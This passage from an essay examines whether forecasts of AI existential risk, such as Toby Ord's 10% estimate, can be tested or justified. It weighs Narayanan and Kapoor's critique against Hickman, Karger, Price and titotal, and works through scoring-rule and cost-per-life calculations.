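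Metaculus's extinction figures do not fit together well. A July 2025 forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, noted that the direct forecast of extinction was then 0.3%, while another set of questions implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. Metaculus users have given a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a collapse of about that size. Multiplying 12% by 22% gives 2.6%, almost nine times the direct forecast. Incentives may explain part of the gap, because a forecast near zero would lose points only if humanity died out, and then no forecasters would be left to be penalized.

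### Whether anyone could detect an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better scoring system might not help, because track records cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates tail risks, which are harmful outcomes of very low probability. A forecaster could be very well calibrated on everyday questions, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and still give a 1% chance to an event whose true probability is 1 in a million.

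Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

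These totals assume that F and G answer different questions. One of them may get an easier set, and that luck affects the scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and the luck cancels out. The following calculation is new and does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor.

Let e = 0.01 be G's minimum and p the true probability of an event. When p is below e, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score is

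p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))

Integrating this from p = 0 to p = e gives the average lead per question, counting the 99% of questions on which there is none:

−e²/4 + e²/2 = e²/4 = 0.000025

The variance of the lead comes almost entirely from the few rare events that do happen:

∫ p (ln(p/e))² dp = e²/4 = 0.000025

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected total lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

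N × e²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × e²/4)

N = 1.645² × 4/e² ≈ 110,000

So about 110,000 questions are enough, roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. Only about 1,100 of them have a true probability below 1%, and an examiner could leave out the rest. The formula's answer is slightly too low, because it treats the total lead as a bell curve although only five or six of the rare events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000. For the Brier score, the same method gives about 80,000 instead of a trillion.

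G is also a hard case, because G's mistakes are small. When G says 1%, the true probability averages 0.5%. Larger exaggerations show up sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If forecasters gave 29 events a 10% chance each, the same probability as Ord's estimate, and none happened, that would be equally strong evidence against their forecasts. The test is impractical for much lower probabilities, because it would take about 30,000 events, none of which happened, to cast the same doubt on forecasts of 1 in 10,000.

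Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster should report the top of the range. But as they say in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 2% should report about 1%, which is also the correct probability given those beliefs.

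Overestimation can therefore be detected if there are enough comparable events. The XPT's 38 questions were far too few, but AI models can answer thousands. The events would also have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred questions about cyberattacks on different banks could all depend on the same software flaw, in which case they would provide much less evidence than 300 independent questions.

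It is harder to say which events are comparable with an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecast, because skill at forecasting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens. Alexander reports that researchers are only beginning to measure how forecasting skill declines on unusual types of questions, and good forecasters already do badly on AI progress.

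Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller disasters caused by AI, which are the nearest comparable events. The institute's 2026 panel made forecasts about such disasters that can eventually be checked. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If it happens, both groups think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035. Nobody has yet tested whether people who forecast smaller disasters well can also forecast an AI catastrophe.

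## Whether refusing to give a number is worse

If neither a method nor a track record can establish Ord's 10%, he could have left the number out. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this would have been "almost irresponsible". A writer who calls a risk "serious" might mean one in ten, or might mean one in a million, which is about the size of the danger people guard against by wearing a seatbelt on a drive to the shops.

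### What words leave out

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, used the same argument against Narayanan and Kapoor. She worked for Metaculus at the time, so she had a professional interest in forecasts. She cites a study, described in a 1999 book on intelligence analysis, in which 23 NATO officers gave widely different meanings for the same phrases about probability. In 1964 the CIA's Sherman Kent proposed that American intelligence agencies tie each phrase to a fixed range of percentages.

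Hickman's other example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. In late January President Biden called an invasion a distinct possibility, and on 9 February an Al Jazeera headline ruled it out. These statements are hard to combine into one forecast. The combined estimate on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The numbers were easier to follow than the headlines, but they could be checked against events within ten weeks, and Ord's estimate can't be.

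Numbers also help people to check their own reasoning. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because today's estimate must include the chance that the attack happens and a catastrophe follows:

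0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's total. Someone who moved from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely" would never have noticed the mistake. But the mistake is also a warning about invented numbers, since the person who wrote these down works with forecasts for a living.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks policy debates need a reference set of probabilities. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. If experts and accurate forecasters published their figures, other people could explain how far their own estimates differed and why, even if the published figures were wrong. Karger compares such a reference set to the regular surveys of expected inflation that economists have used since the 1960s.

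The institute's project with 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and others sceptical, is better evidence for Karger's view. The two groups' estimates of the risk this century differed more than a hundredfold. The institute also asked them about the next thousand years, and widened the question to include disasters in which AI kills at least half of humanity and leaves the survivors much worse off. On that question, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would become so dangerous, and they might not have discovered this if they had only called AI safe or unsafe.

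### How numbers mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers communicate better than words. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. But the experts who were baffled by her remark noticed that she used the word differently only because she gave a number.

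Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, although they strongly disagree with its content. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so two people who accepted both figures could sign the statement even if their estimates of AI risk differed thirtyfold.

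Published numbers also influence later ones. MichaelA warned that readers might anchor on Ord's table, and admitted to moving quite significantly towards Ord's views just from learning what they were. Suppose ten people each put the risk at 1%, read Ord's 10% and move halfway towards it. A survey would then find ten estimates of 5.5%, which would look like independent support for Ord even though most of each estimate came from him. MichaelA suggested that people also publish what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's views, but was still glad that Ord had included the table, because it helps readers see where they disagree with Ord.

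Some people who take the danger seriously dislike exchanging these numbers. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King urges people working to reduce the risk to drop the term, because it can refer to a catastrophe within ten years, within two centuries, or only if someone builds superintelligence. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, which puts the risk at about 80%, accepts that people mean different things by the term and may copy each other's answers. But it defends the number as a quick way to learn someone's view, since a person who answers 1% needs to hear the basic arguments and a person who answers 80% doesn't. Ord avoids much of the ambiguity by stating a time period and defining the catastrophe.

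Even a well-defined probability of catastrophe can mislead. A reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that the number isn't tied to any particular response to the danger, so people may treat it as a fact of nature and give up. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any large asteroid on a collision course, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but a government would be wrong to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. To judge a policy, a government needs the probability of catastrophe with the policy and the probability without it. Ord's 10% is neither, because it already allows for some human response.

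### When the size of the risk matters

To test Ord's view that a 2% risk and a 10% risk call for similar action, imagine a measure that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of an extinction risk to 8 billion people. The expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × risk × 0.1

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | $1,250 |
| 2% | 16 million | $6,250 |
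| 0.38%, the median XPT superforecaster's estimate | 3 million | $33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 800 | $125 million |

A government that would pay $10 million to save a life should adopt the measure in the first three cases and reject it in the last. The decision changes at a risk of about 1 in 80,000, so Ord is right about a measure at this price. He is less clearly right about more expensive measures. If the same measure cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, it would have to save 10 million lives to be worth adopting, and the superforecasters' estimate would no longer justify it.

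The reduction of a tenth is as much a guess as the risk itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can be sure whether some policies would lower the risk or raise it. A restriction that raises the risk by a given fraction does more harm if the risk is 10% than if it is 2%, and a better estimate of the risk would not show a government whether its restriction raises or lowers it.

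Ord's reply fails if one in a million is a plausible estimate, because the decision then depends on which estimate is right. The blogger titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that estimates like Ord's could be this far off. When people estimate many uncertain risks and rank them, they have probably overestimated the one at the top. titotal simulated a researcher who assesses 100 threats and gets within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The top threat typically looked like a 1% risk when the true figure was about one in a million.

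The result depends heavily on the settings. If errors are smaller and large true risks are more common, the median overestimate falls from 60,000 times to a little over 100 times. The original settings also imply that only one threat in 100,000 has a true risk of 1% or more. titotal chose the distribution because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow similar curves, but concedes that there are no data on human extinction to check it against. The one-in-a-million figure therefore has no firmer basis than Ord's 10%. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right should average them, which gives about 5%, and act much as Ord recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the equal weights are another guess.

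The table counts only people alive today. Ord also described a simple model that includes future centuries, in which the size of the risk doesn't matter at all. If the risk in every century is r, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average. Halving this century's risk adds r/2 to the chance of reaching the rest of that future, so the expected gain is

r/2 × 1/r = 1/2

or half a century, whatever r is. Koehler found this suspicious. Ord agreed that a more realistic model would allow for the risk to fall later, in which case a high risk now makes the work more valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended the model and found that higher estimates of risk tended to weaken the case for reducing it. If later centuries are just as dangerous, surviving this one gains less.

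Counting future people can also make almost any estimate sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a post by Thorstad, cites a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. That implies a future population of

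100,000,000 / 0.00000001 = 10¹⁶

With that many people at stake, the measure in the table would save a billion expected lives even if the risk were one in a million.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the case for action doesn't need tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous populations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a 1% risk to billions of living people could justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, so that estimate needs good support. This is a reasonable demand, but it has little to do with Pascal's wager, because a 1% risk isn't tiny and governments often spend money to prevent less likely disasters.

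### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, whatever the stakes, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, it owes the people who lose out an explanation they can examine, and a forecaster's 10% estimate without reasons is not one. Karger partly agrees, and says a policymaker will find it easier to rely on analysts who explain how something could happen than on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online.

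This is a strong argument against basing a law on Ord's number alone, but it is not an argument for leaving the number out. A law based on the word "serious" would be no easier to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 supports both sides. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put it at about 1 in 100. If both groups had given their numbers before the launch, the thousandfold gap would have been hard to miss. But the engineers who tried to stop the launch used data, not an overall probability, to argue that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and their managers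 could have examined that argument.

Hickman thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely on unstated probabilities of their own. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. When they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, she asks what range. She also objects that they call the risk "negligible". That objection is less fair, because they say only that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible.

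Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on advocates of restrictions, who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. This is a fair reason to examine Ord's number more strictly than a sceptic's. But it does not exempt their own forecast that restrictions would raise the risk. They support that forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* by arguing that if a few companies control AI, many products will share the same weaknesses and fewer researchers will be able to study safety. These mechanisms are plausible but have no probability attached, much like Ord's reasons for fearing a loss of control. One reader of their 2024 essay asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if the risk is so hard to forecast.

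Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room case, because wrongly ignoring an existential risk would be the worst mistake. But the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. It is small if a government funds research and large if it bans a useful technology, so Price's rule suits decisions about research funding, while Narayanan and Kapoor's suits decisions about bans.

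In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor complain, among other things, that extraordinary measures tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes this complaint and disagrees with it. An existential catastrophe can only be an anticipated harm, because once it had happened it would be too late to act. If this complaint were decisive, no estimate of existential risk could justify a restriction, however good the evidence.

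### Acting without an agreed number

A range is the simplest improvement on a point estimate. Ord's factor of 3 turns the table's 80 million expected lives into a range of 27 million to 240 million, and the $100 billion measure is worthwhile anywhere in that range. A range helps less when people disagree about where it should lie, as the XPT's experts and superforecasters did.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser recommend stating how much confidence a probability deserves, based on the quality of the evidence, how far reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite their work, think AI forecasts do badly on evidence and agreement. The forecasts may not respond much to new information either. The institute's worried and sceptical forecasters looked for questions that would be settled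 by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. On average, they expected the best question to close about 4% of the gap between them, so a government that waits for them to agree could wait a long time.

Price's rule for deciding what to investigate is that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. By that standard, even a one-in-a-million risk deserves attention, so people who disagree about Ord's 10% can still agree to study the danger. But they can't use the rule to decide how much to spend or what to forbid.

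*AI as Normal Technology* goes further and recommends policies that would be useful whether or not AI becomes uncontrollable. Governments could fund research on AI risks, require developers to be more open, protect whistleblowers, build early warning systems and strengthen institutions such as the free press. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct.

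Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some policies that don't pass this test, and here the probability becomes hard to avoid. They want governments to promote competition, partly through open releases of AI models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise caution and a readiness to change course. Suppose that such a policy brings a benefit B if AI stays controllable and a cost C if it doesn't, and that p is the chance that it doesn't. The policy has a positive expected value only if

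(1 − p)B > pC

p < B / (B + C)

If the harm from open releases would be 99 times the benefit, promoting them is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because nobody can measure the inputs. But a government that promotes open releases is still acting as if the probability were low enough, even if nobody states a number.
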